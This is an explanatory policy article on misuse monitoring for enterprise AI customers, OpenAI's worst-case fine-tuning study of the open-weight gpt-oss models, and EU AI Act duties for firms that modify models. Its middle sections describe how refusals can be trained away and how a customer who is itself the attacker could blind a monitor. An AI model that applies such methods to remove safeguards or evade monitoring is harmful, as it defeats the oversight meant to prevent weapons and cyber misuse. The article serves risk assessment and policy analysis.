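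These questions come from the developer's threat model. Anthropic's lower weapons threshold, for example, concerns help for people with basic technical backgrounds, so an answer that a senior virologist would already know might matter a great deal if a junior technician received it. Few corporate security teams will have thought about their colleagues in these terms. When the two systems were announced, neither developer had disclosed the specific criteria it uses to judge activity unsafe. Keeping the criteria secret presumably makes the detectors harder to evade, but it also leaves customers less able to interpret a flag. A customer could ask the developer's specialists for help, but to get a useful answer it might have to show them the confidential material it adopted the system to protect.

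False alarms add to the difficulty. Suppose 20,000 employees of a drug company use the model and two of them misuse it. A monitor that caught both and wrongly flagged only 0.5% of the rest would produce about 102 alerts, 100 of them false. People can clear false positives, which is one reason Anthropic gives for the value of human review, but a reviewer who has cleared forty harmless cases in a row may clear the next one too quickly. The customer also has to pay for the reviewer's time, although Anthropic doesn't charge for the system itself.

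### If the customer does nothing, or is the attacker

Anthropic's announcement says that once a flag reaches the customer, "their people take it from there". The announcement sets no deadline for reviewing the flag and does not require the customer to tell Anthropic what the review found, although individual contracts may do so. Apart from any duty the law imposes, Anthropic relies on the customer's own interest in responding.

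A customer has a strong interest in investigating misuse when it is the victim, as when an intruder uses a bank's credentials. That interest is weaker when an employee uses the company's account to harm someone else, because an investigation could expose the company to embarrassment or a lawsuit. OpenAI makes customers with zero retention responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies, which gives them another reason to investigate.

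The arrangement works worst when the attacker controls the customer's side. If the customer were a front company, or a small firm whose only security administrator was misusing the model, the alerts would go to the people responsible for the misuse. The customer also controls the keys and storage, so a dishonest one might try to delete records or block the monitor from reading them. Anthropic's eligibility check should keep out many such customers, since a large bank has regulators and a reputation to lose, but it's less useful against a dishonest insider at a legitimate firm.

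Anthropic still has some power to act against misuse. It says that its usage policy, real-time classifiers and enforcement systems continue to apply to all traffic under the temporary zero-retention arrangement, which it may withdraw in response to misuse. The same presumably holds under the new system. But Anthropic may have no reason to act, because the real-time classifiers can miss a pattern of misuse that develops slowly, and the flag for it goes to the customer.

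OpenAI is in a better position here, because a report of severe biological misuse reaches it even if the customer ignores the alert. It can cut off access in response, but without seeing the content it may have trouble telling a weapons project from vaccine research. For severe risks, a power called Safety Retention also lets OpenAI withdraw zero retention for particular models and customers, keep the content its classifiers flag, and have people read it. OpenAI must first notify the customer in writing. This is fair to a hospital that has done nothing wrong, but it would also warn a front company that OpenAI was about to start reading its prompts.

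## Open-weight release: rating a model for what others may train it to do

OpenAI can cut off a customer, or start keeping that customer's prompts, only because the model runs on servers that OpenAI or a partner controls. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control. On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under a license that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute them. The larger model fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, and the smaller one needs about as much memory as a good laptop has.

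In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that determined attackers could retrain the models, and that it could not then add protections or revoke access. It therefore tried to rate the larger model by what others might train it to do. If that rating holds for later modifications, a firm that fine-tunes gpt-oss inherits a finding it probably could not have afforded to make itself.

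### OpenAI's rules for modified models

When OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, its *Preparedness Framework* calls for additional testing that matches the access people will get, so the testers should fine-tune the model themselves. Someone who holds the weights can train away the refusals that an API customer, who can only send prompts, has to work around.

The framework has looser rules for models derived from a parent below High. OpenAI ordinarily exempts them from new safety measures unless it suspects a significant gain in ability. This applies whether OpenAI fine-tunes the parent, distills it (trains another model on its outputs) or quantizes it (stores its numbers less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware). The Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases.

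Later in 2025, OpenAI itself used gpt-oss as a parent model. Neowin's *OpenAI unveils new open-weight models for AI safety* describes gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of fine-tuned versions that classify text according to a safety policy the user writes. Training a model to label messages seems unlikely to make it better at building weapons, so the rule suits this kind of case.

The rule works for OpenAI because it has the parent model's test results, knows what the new training contained and employs people who can tell when a retest is needed. An outside firm that fine-tunes gpt-oss usually has only the published summary.

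### Playing the attacker

Before gpt-oss, developers of open-weight models commonly estimated misuse risk by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that the refusal rate describes only the released version. Before the release, these OpenAI researchers trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as they could make it.

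Their imagined attacker has strong technical skills, can gather specialist data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but cannot build a comparable model from scratch. They first cut the model's refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly zero without damaging its general abilities. They then trained one version for biology, with a web browser, and another for cybersecurity, with a browser and a command line. OpenAI has not released either version.

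They compared the results with OpenAI o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High, and with three open-weight models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking). For biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what an attacker might already get from o3 by jailbreaking it. The comparison with o3 helps show whether gpt-oss could reach High, and the comparison with the open models helps show whether releasing it would make much difference.

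The biology version did well on written knowledge but worse at working out why an experiment had failed. The model card includes most of the expert scores.

| Test | What it measures | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | Knowledge and planning across five stages, from idea to release | About 20% | Above the experts |
| Tacit knowledge | Know-how that is hard to find in writing | 63% for a strong individual expert, 80% for the experts' consensus | Between the two |
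| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% for the median expert | Below the median expert |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in 52 unpublished procedures | 36.4% for a strong individual expert | Below the expert |

Compared with o3, the fine-tuned model was one point better on tacit knowledge and worse on the other three tests. In the model card's results, which are for the final release instead of a near-final version, o3 is slightly ahead on tacit knowledge too. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran four more tests and found that the worst-case versions performed about as well as o3 on average, and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

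Training for cybersecurity achieved much less. Wallace and colleagues used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to recover a hidden string. The model improved only slightly, within the margin of error, on harder, professional-level challenges held out of training, and it stayed below o3. They also tested models on carrying out a whole attack in five simulated networks, and neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss completed one without hints.

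The model failed mostly for reasons that had little to do with hacking. It misjudged how long commands would take, handled its tools badly and abandoned promising approaches. It made no attempt to use its browser 74% of the time, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Other ways of drawing out its abilities added at most four percentage points.

An attacker can also simply try again. To estimate how much this would help, Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve for the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts:

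P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and α measures how much new attempts differ from old ones. If α is 1, the attempts are independent, and a model with a 5% chance per attempt needs 28 attempts to have a 75% chance of success. If the model tends to repeat its mistakes and α is 0.5, it needs about 730. For gpt-oss, the fitted curve reaches 75% on the professional challenges at 367 attempts. Someone searching open-source code for flaws on their own computer could make that many attempts, but on a live network, hundreds of failures would probably expose the attacker.

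The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in biology or cybersecurity, even after this training. OpenAI also had METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang review the method. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they marked as highly urgent. The changes included more training data on debugging laboratory procedures and a new test of that skill. The biology finding depends heavily on the model's weakness in that skill.

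### How long "below High" stays true

A finding about future versions of a model has to hold even when others have better training data, better tools and methods not yet known at the time. The gpt-oss finding is weakest on data. Wallace and colleagues describe their datasets as fairly small and incomplete, and the cybersecurity set contained no real, previously unknown software flaws. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites several studies showing that the content of the training data strongly affects how well hostile fine-tuning works.

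A contract laboratory might fine-tune gpt-oss on ten years of its own records of failed experiments and how its staff fixed them, to make an assistant that saves its technicians time. But it would be training the model in the skill whose weakness kept it below High, with data that OpenAI did not have. Wallace and colleagues recognize that harmful ability can be a byproduct of training for ordinary science or security work. Someone would have to test the laboratory's version to find out whether it reached High.

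The study's tools were also basic, and more elaborate scaffolds have improved results in other research. Both gpt-oss models handle only text, which limits their use in laboratory work that depends on images. A downstream firm could partly get around this limit by adding a separate model that describes images.

Methods developed after a model's release are the hardest to account for. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, find that improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training. People can apply many of these techniques to an open-weight model years after its release. *Open Technical Problems* calls the unused potential a "capability overhang" and notes that researchers do not understand it well for open-weight models.

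In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues wrote that existing frontier models were solidly below High for cybersecurity. Thirteen months later, OpenAI rated Astra Critical. Today's attacker can therefore draw on methods, and on help from other models, that the 2025 testers did not have. Astra's rating doesn't show that anyone could train gpt-oss to the same level, because Astra is a different model.

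The finding probably still holds for most firms. Few downstream companies would spend millions of dollars on fine-tuning, and fewer have training software as good as OpenAI's. The cybersecurity failures came mainly from weak general abilities, which narrow training doesn't seem to fix. An insurer that fine-tunes gpt-oss on claims forms can reasonably assume that it has not created a High model. That assumption is less safe for the laboratory or for a security company with a large private collection of working exploits.

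Researchers have not settled what a sufficient test would include. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), it is still unclear how to rigorously estimate a model's worst-case behavior under realistic tampering. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends that developers consider a range of possible variants, including pruned, merged or directly edited models. OpenAI's study, by contrast, relied mainly on one kind of further training.

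The worst-case study is also only a lower bound by OpenAI's own standard, because it is a one-time test. For models covered by EU law, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* provides for an updated report if further training materially changes a model's capabilities. OpenAI also records foreseeable conditions that might invalidate its reasons for accepting a model's risk. Such a list would be more useful to a downstream modifier than the rating alone, because the modifier could check its plans against the list. If OpenAI changed its mind about gpt-oss, however, it could publish a new report but could not recall copies already downloaded.

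### The marginal-risk argument

OpenAI also considered marginal risk, which is how much releasing gpt-oss would add to the danger that already existed. If an attacker can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one protects few people. OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than for earlier releases because the company would have no meaningful way to intervene after release.

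OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. When Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, OpenAI added them to the comparison and found them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance what open models could do. They had not given the rival models the same hostile training, so they probably underestimated those models and overestimated how much gpt-oss would add.

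This reasoning lets risk build up, because each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose the best open model scores 20% on TroubleshootingBench, and each new release scores three points more than the last. Each developer can truthfully say that its release makes little difference, but the sixth scores 38%, above the strong expert's 36.4%. Wallace and colleagues recognize this danger and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well. OpenAI did so for gpt-oss by also testing it against the High threshold, which does not change when a competitor releases a model.

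Models with equal test scores can also differ in who is able to use them. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) treats equal benchmark scores as only one input to a release decision. It proposes that a reviewer name the groups a release would affect, list each group's existing alternatives, and estimate how much more each could do within a set period. The reviewer would also say what protections defenders could put in place and when. A well-funded state laboratory might gain almost nothing from gpt-oss, while someone with one graphics card and little patience might gain more from a model that is easy to run. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure ease of use.

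The marginal-risk clause in the *Preparedness Framework* covers a different situation, in which a rival has released a High or Critical model with weaker safeguards and OpenAI wants to lower its own. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would even consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one, but the conditions are stricter than that summary suggests. Among other things, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

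OpenAI did not need the clause for gpt-oss because it had found the model to be below High. The requirement to stay more protective would be difficult to meet for a future open-weight model at High. OpenAI could not check users' identities or monitor their computers, so it would have to rely on protections inside the weights, which users could try to remove.

### Losing refusals without gaining ability

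Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) write in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that downstream developers can raise a model's risk by improving its capabilities or by weakening its safety features. Developers can do either by accident. Only improved capabilities can move a model across OpenAI's thresholds. OpenAI's testers deliberately use a version that almost never refuses, so removing the refusals from the released model cannot change its rating.

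On the long-form biorisk questions, the released gpt-oss scored about 0% because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the human experts. Wallace and colleagues attribute their biology improvements partly to the end of refusals and partly to greater ability. On this test, the released model presumably had much of the knowledge already. Users would notice an enormous difference between the two versions, but both are below the High threshold.

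| What happens to the model | Ability to cause severe harm | Refusals | Capability rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone trains away its refusals | About the same | Almost none left | Unchanged |
| A laboratory trains it to fix failed experiments | May rise | May weaken | May need to change |
| A bank trains it on customer-service conversations | Probably about the same | May weaken | Unchanged |

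There is strong evidence that people can deliberately remove a model's refusals. By 2023 researchers had published several demonstrations, including one on Meta's Llama 2, *BadLlama: Cheaply Removing Safety Fine-Tuning from Llama 2-Chat 13B*. Developers have since tried to build models that resist such training, with limited success. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse these protections. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* reports that the best methods for making a model unlearn dangerous knowledge withstand only several hundred steps of hostile training.

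Removing dangerous material before a model learns it looks more promising. The *Singapore Consensus* describes a 2025 experiment in which filtering text about biological hazards out of the initial training data made a model more than ten times as resistant to learning those abilities later as protections added after that training did. But when OpenAI filtered the gpt-oss training data for hazardous content and cut several biology datasets roughly in half, gpt-oss still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability without the same cut. The data left in those datasets may explain part of the difference between the two results. The experiment also measured how hard it is to teach a model something new, while OpenAI's tests measured how much a model already knows.

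Accidental damage to a model's safeguards matters more to an ordinary firm than deliberate removal, because the firm has no wish to remove them. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported such damage in a 2023 study, *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, which Williams and colleagues cite. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), an essay on open-weight policy, also concludes, from later research on how durable safety training is, that well-meaning users can weaken a model's safeguards without knowing it. This work shows that the problem is real, but a bank can't use it to predict how much its own training data will weaken a particular model's safeguards. Nor can the bank rely on studies of hostile fine-tuning, because attackers, unlike banks, choose training examples for their effect on refusals.

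The bank can measure the effect itself. Before fine-tuning, it could give the model 1,000 requests that the model should refuse, covering fraud, harassment and other harms the bank's customers might cause or suffer, and then repeat the test on the fine-tuned version. If the original refuses 980 and the new version refuses 900, harmful answers have risen fivefold, from 20 to 100, on the harms the bank is most likely to face. Even so, the model's weapons capabilities might be unchanged, and under OpenAI's inheritance rule the new version would ordinarily need no extra measures.

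Even if the model's refusals were perfect, the bank would lack some of the protections an API customer gets. OpenAI warns that companies using gpt-oss may need to add safeguards to match those built into its hosted products. It called the document a model card instead of a system card because other people build the systems and make their own decisions about safety. The bank therefore has to provide its own monitoring and decide when to suspend an account or withdraw the product, but it has no control over anyone else's copy of the model.

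### Few other models have had this test

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* says developers should treat testing under hostile fine-tuning as a necessary step before an open release. Developers do not yet do this routinely. *Open Technical Problems* identifies gpt-oss as the only known frontier open-weight model whose developer has reported such tests from before release. A firm that trains a product on another company's weights, as the coding company Cursor did with Kimi K2.5, will therefore seldom have such results to rely on.

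*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that open-weight models have come much closer to the best closed ones. OpenAI could release gpt-oss without showing that its safeguards would survive tampering, because it had concluded that even a version fine-tuned to cause harm fell below High. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. To release such a model, a developer would need safeguards that still work after others retrain it, and current techniques do not reliably provide them.

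## The EU AI Act's division of duties along the value chain

The tests, monitoring and release decisions described so far mostly rest on developers' own promises. The European Union's AI Act legally requires particular firms to do some of this work. It has one set of rules for general-purpose models and another for the products built from them, so a firm's duties depend largely on which it supplies.

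### Models and systems

Under the Act, a model is a component that becomes part of an AI system when someone adds others, such as a user interface. The rules for models apply only to the provider, the firm that develops a general-purpose model (or has one developed) and first supplies it in the EU under its own name. The rules for systems also cover deployers, importers and distributors, as the European Commission explains in its FAQ on the Act.

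"Deployer" has a narrower meaning in the Act than in ordinary discussion of AI. If a start-up sells a security assistant built on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI is the provider of the model, and the start-up is a "downstream provider" because it supplies a system that contains another firm's model. The deployers are the start-up's corporate customers, who use the assistant in their own work.

A provider outside the EU has the same duties if it puts a model on the EU market. If a developer clearly excludes the EU from a model's distribution and another firm sells a product containing the model there, that firm becomes the model's provider. It would then have to give regulators a description of how the model was trained, which it probably could not write because it did not train the model.

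### What the documentation leaves out

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give separate documentation to downstream firms, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Annex XII of the Act lists what the downstream documentation must contain. In its questions and answers on general-purpose models, the European Commission groups the contents roughly as follows:

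- the tasks the model is intended for and the rules on acceptable use
- its architecture, number of parameters, and input and output formats
- instructions and tools for building it into a product
- the type and origin of its data, and how the developer selected it

The provider must supply this information unprompted and keep it up to date, but the list does not include the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. Evaluation results belong in the documentation for the authorities. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can request that documentation. The regulator can therefore see the evidence behind a capability finding, but the firm building on the model has no clear right to it.

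A downstream firm could argue that it needs more information, because the documentation is supposed to help it understand the model's "capabilities and limitations", and a Critical rating for cyberattacks is surely relevant to that. OpenAI publishes much of this information in its system cards anyway, but another developer could meet every documentation requirement and say very little about weapons.

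Firms can also have trouble getting the documentation they are owed. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) describes an IT company that sells a platform of chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and struggled to ensure that OpenAI delivered the required documents.

Developers of free and open-source models do not have to prepare either set of documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk. To qualify for this exemption, they must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, including its capabilities and limitations. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, but neither would help a bank judge whether its fine-tuned copy has become dangerous.

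### A threshold that moves with the frontier

The Act's nearest equivalent to a developer's capability threshold is the category of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Article 51 places a model in this category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this for any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps of training. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can consider, among other factors, how autonomously the model works and uses tools.

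OpenAI's High level describes a fixed ability. Inclusion in the EU category depends on how a model compares with the frontier, and the Commission expects the required level of capability to change over time. A model could be among the most advanced without reaching High in biology. A customer therefore cannot infer from a model's inclusion in the EU category which severe harms it could help cause.

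A provider may contest the classification by showing that its model lags behind the frontier. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), safeguards count toward managing a model's risk but are not grounds for changing its classification.

Article 55 gives providers of these models four extra duties. They must evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and the equipment it runs on from theft and attack. These duties continue throughout the model's life, and the Commission treats every later version that the same provider develops from the same large initial training run as the same model.

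These duties should lead the provider to consider downstream use, because the Act defines systemic risk partly as risk that can spread "at scale across the value chain". But the reports go to the AI Office and sometimes to national authorities. Article 55 does not require OpenAI to give the start-up its threat model or tell it which uses would invalidate the assessment.

### High-risk is about the use

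The rules for systems use another term, "high-risk", that is easy to confuse with OpenAI's ratings. It covers AI systems intended for certain sensitive uses and those that serve as safety components in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act lists eight sensitive areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and names particular uses within each.

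A simple model that ranks job applicants can therefore be part of a high-risk system, while a writing assistant built on a model rated Critical for cybersecurity ordinarily would not be high-risk. The law regulates the job-ranking tool mainly to protect applicants from harm, and doesn't require evidence that the model can build a weapon.

Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers must also make sure that any input data they control is relevant, monitor the system's performance, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If a deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them.

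The duty to suspend use gives a hospital or employer authority similar to that of a developer's safety panel. But the hospital would act on what it sees in its own wards, and would have no duty to act merely because the developer had reclassified the underlying model from below High to High.

Under Article 25, a firm that did not build a high-risk system can still become its provider and take on the much heavier duties that go with that role, including a formal assessment before the system goes on sale. This happens in three ways:

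1. The firm puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
2. It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk. A modification is substantial if the original provider's assessment did not foresee it and it affects the system's compliance or intended purpose.
3. It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

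A recruitment agency that used a general office chatbot to rank candidates would be in the third situation without having trained anything. The chatbot's original provider would no longer count as the provider of that system, but it would have to cooperate by supplying information and technical access, unless it had clearly said that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system.

Suppliers therefore have good reason to exclude high-risk uses. Under draft guidance from May 2026, a product may count as high-risk if its supplier presents it as broadly applicable and does not exclude such uses, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). The IT company with the GPT-4 chatbots excluded these uses in its policy and blocked them by technical means. An exclusion protects the supplier, but a customer who ignores it can take on a provider's duties while knowing very little about the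 model.

### One third of the original compute

Article 25 concerns AI systems, and the Act has no comparable rule for a firm that modifies a general-purpose model. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission filled this gap by treating the firm as the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold for such a change is the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute.

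A modifier may not know the original figure, since developers often keep it secret. If the modifier also cannot estimate the figure, it uses a third of one of the Act's general thresholds instead.

| What the modifier knows | Rule | Line in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| The original used 6 × 10^25 FLOP | One third of the original | 2 × 10^25 |
| The figure is unknown, and the original poses systemic risk | 10^25 ÷ 3 | About 3.3 × 10^24 |
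| The figure is unknown, and the original does not pose systemic risk | 10^23 ÷ 3 | About 3.3 × 10^22 |

Under the fallbacks, a developer's secrecy can increase its customer's legal duties. Suppose a firm uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify the model in the first row. That is about 8% of the original compute, so if the firm knows the original figure, it is well below the line. If the developer has kept the figure secret and the firm cannot estimate it, the same work puts the firm above the fallback and makes it the provider of a model with systemic risk.

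Most firms are far below both compute thresholds. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data, so a firm that retrains the whole model without changing its size would need about a third as much data as the original developer used. If the contract laboratory wants to fine-tune a model that was trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), it would need about 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Its records of ten years of failed experiments might come to 200 million tokens, which is 25,000 times less.

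When firms count compute for models with systemic risk, they must include the compute used to generate private training data, even for samples they discard. A firm that produces 100 answers and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100. This could matter for firms that train models on many of the models' own attempts at a task. But a firm that distills a stronger model into a weaker one need not count the compute used to train the stronger model, so it can gain a good deal of ability from that model while counting only its own compute.

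If a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's API, it may be unclear which of them modified it. The Commission would decide case by case, and an important factor is who controls the weights. When OpenAI keeps the weights on its own servers, there is a fair argument that OpenAI is still responsible for the fine-tuned version. A firm that downloads and fine-tunes an open-weight model cannot make this argument, because it controls the weights itself.

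### What a modifier owes above and below the line

Once a modifier becomes a provider, its duties under Article 53 cover only the modification. It must document what it changed, and its copyright policy and training-data summary need to cover only the data it added. If it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative in the EU, unless the open-source exemption applies.

If the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks and take on the duties of Article 55. The guidelines do not explain how to limit those duties to the modification, and doing so seems difficult in practice. Whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen depends on everything it has learned, including during the original developer's training, so a useful test has to cover the whole model.

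Responsibility for changes below the threshold is less clear. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) infers that the original provider remains responsible for these changes even though it did not make them, except perhaps when the modifier sells the model under its own name. For an open-weight model, this responsibility has almost no practical meaning, because the developer cannot know what the laboratory's copy learned from the laboratory's records. The original documentation can then stay formally in force even though it no longer describes the modified model.

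The Commission's 2025 draft was stricter than the final rule. It would have made a modification count above roughly 3 × 10^21 FLOP, a third of the cutoff then proposed for a general-purpose model, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models*. For an original model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the final rule sets the threshold at 10^24 FLOP, more than 300 times higher. The Commission repeated the one-third rule unchanged in its 2026 FAQ. It still expects few modifications to cross the threshold, but more as firms use more compute on them. The rule could affect Cursor's Composer 2, a coding model trained on top of Kimi K2.5.

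### Reusing an earlier safety assessment

The guidelines specify who has duties, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes one way to carry them out. Independent experts wrote this voluntary code for the Commission, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral have committed to it. Its safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. A provider that does not follow the Code must show the AI Office that its own methods are adequate.

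Under the safety chapter, the provider defines measurable risk tiers for each systemic risk, much like the developers' thresholds. The tiers are based on the model's capabilities and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The provider uses them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* contains tiers of this kind. Because each provider sets its own tiers, a modifier that builds on two companies' models may have to work with two scales.

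The Code also lets providers avoid repeating a full assessment for every variant. A provider may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, one risk at a time. The reference model must generally have been through the full process already or have been on the market before the Code appeared. The provider then has to meet three conditions:

- It foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
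- The new model scores no higher on relevant, inexpensive benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
- The provider knows of no other change, for example in safeguards or in what the model can connect to, that would be likely to raise the risk.

This resembles OpenAI's rule for models derived from a parent below High, but it requires some testing, whereas OpenAI's rule ordinarily relies on there being no reason for suspicion. It also refers to safeguards and tools, so a variant could fail because its refusals had weakened, even if its abilities were unchanged.

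The shortcut is much more useful to the original developer than to anyone else. To use it, a provider needs good visibility into the reference model, including its capabilities, tendencies and protections. The Code assumes that a company has this for its own models. Another firm would need all the information necessary for a full assessment, including the model's weights, but someone who downloads an open-weight model usually gets only the weights. A modifier that has used a third of the original compute to improve the model will also probably see its benchmark scores rise, at least in the areas it trained for.

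Under the Code's transparency chapter, providers commit to answering downstream firms' requests for necessary further information, normally within 14 days. Under the safety chapter, providers should also make it easier for downstream firms to report serious incidents to them. A bank could use these commitments to ask specific questions, such as whether OpenAI's assessment assumed that the refusals would stay in place. But the bank still has no general right to read the confidential report that the AI Office receives.

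### A simple line and cheap, dangerous changes

The best reason to use compute is that a firm can calculate it before training. To find out whether a new dataset makes a model better at biology, a firm would have to train the model and then test it, and few firms have the staff for that. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that a Commission spokesperson called the similar test for what counts as a general-purpose model fairly straightforward, and noted that many EU businesses do not develop their own models.

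Testing every modification would also waste a lot of money. If 10,000 firms fine-tuned models and each paid €200,000 for biology and cybersecurity tests, the total would be €2 billion, and nearly all of them would find nothing. The original developer can test the parent model once, with better staff and tools. By similar logic, the Commission holds modifiers responsible above the threshold because it thinks the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such large changes will affect the model's systemic risk.

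Developers cannot always foresee small changes to their models. Endal and colleagues, most of whom advise or run companies that use these models, warn that changes needing little compute can significantly alter a model's risks. They draw on work by Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg, who count fine-tuning, distillation and jailbreaking by changing a model's parameters as substantial modifications. Hacker and Holweg look at how a change affects behavior and risk, regardless of how much compute it takes.

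The compute test can miss training that undoes a model's refusals, which can take 100 or fewer examples. If there were 100 examples of 1,000 tokens each, the dataset would have 100,000 tokens, and one pass through it would use about 50 million times less compute than the threshold in the laboratory example. The test can also err in the other direction. A firm could use a third of the original compute to teach a model several European languages and take on new duties without making the model any better at designing weapons.

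In principle, the general test covers dangerous modifications that take little compute. A company that stripped the refusals from a model with systemic risk and sold the result would arguably have changed that risk significantly, and the one-third figure is only indicative. But the Commission has been unclear about how much room this leaves. Its guidelines explicitly allow exceptions in both directions when compute is used to decide whether a model is general-purpose. They don't explicitly allow exceptions for modifications. In its questions and answers on general-purpose models, the Commission says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", which it identifies as using more than a third of the original compute.

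Both readings are defensible, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. Until it does, a small firm will naturally rely on the compute threshold. This seems reasonable for a bank that trains a model on customer-service conversations. But the threshold is a poor guide for the laboratory, whose data is dangerous because of its subject and takes little compute to train on. A threshold low enough to cover the laboratory would also cover the bank, so a better test would have to consider what the model learns from the new data. Researchers have proposed other triggers for modifiers along these lines.

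Endal and colleagues suggest that firms choose between a cautious approach, in which they document every adaptation, and a pragmatic one, in which they assume they are providers only if they cross the compute threshold or clearly change the model's behavior or risk. They recommend a risk assessment in either case. The cautious approach takes little extra work for a firm that already keeps records of its training. The documentation describes the change but provides no new evidence about what the model can do.

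### What applies in December 2026

The Act's rules for models are in force, but most of its rules for high-risk systems are not yet. The EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, so that technical standards and other support would be ready first.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of model providers under Articles 53 and 55 |
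| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and education, including the duties in Articles 25 and 26 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

The extra time for older models can cover some recent releases, because the Commission treats later versions from the same initial training run as one model. A product with a new name may therefore still have until August 2027 to comply. OpenAI published gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, which appears to have been three days too late to qualify. Endal and colleagues note an awkward case in which a firm that substantially modifies an older model today must provide documentation before the original provider has to.

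The Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to reduce risks or withdraw the model from the market. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers give a regulator outside the company authority over its model. They are weakest for open-weight models, because nobody can recall copies that have already been downloaded.

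The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 and asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that dozens of companies received the requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said they covered security, outside evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. Answers about monitoring could eventually show regulators how well a developer understands what its customers have built.

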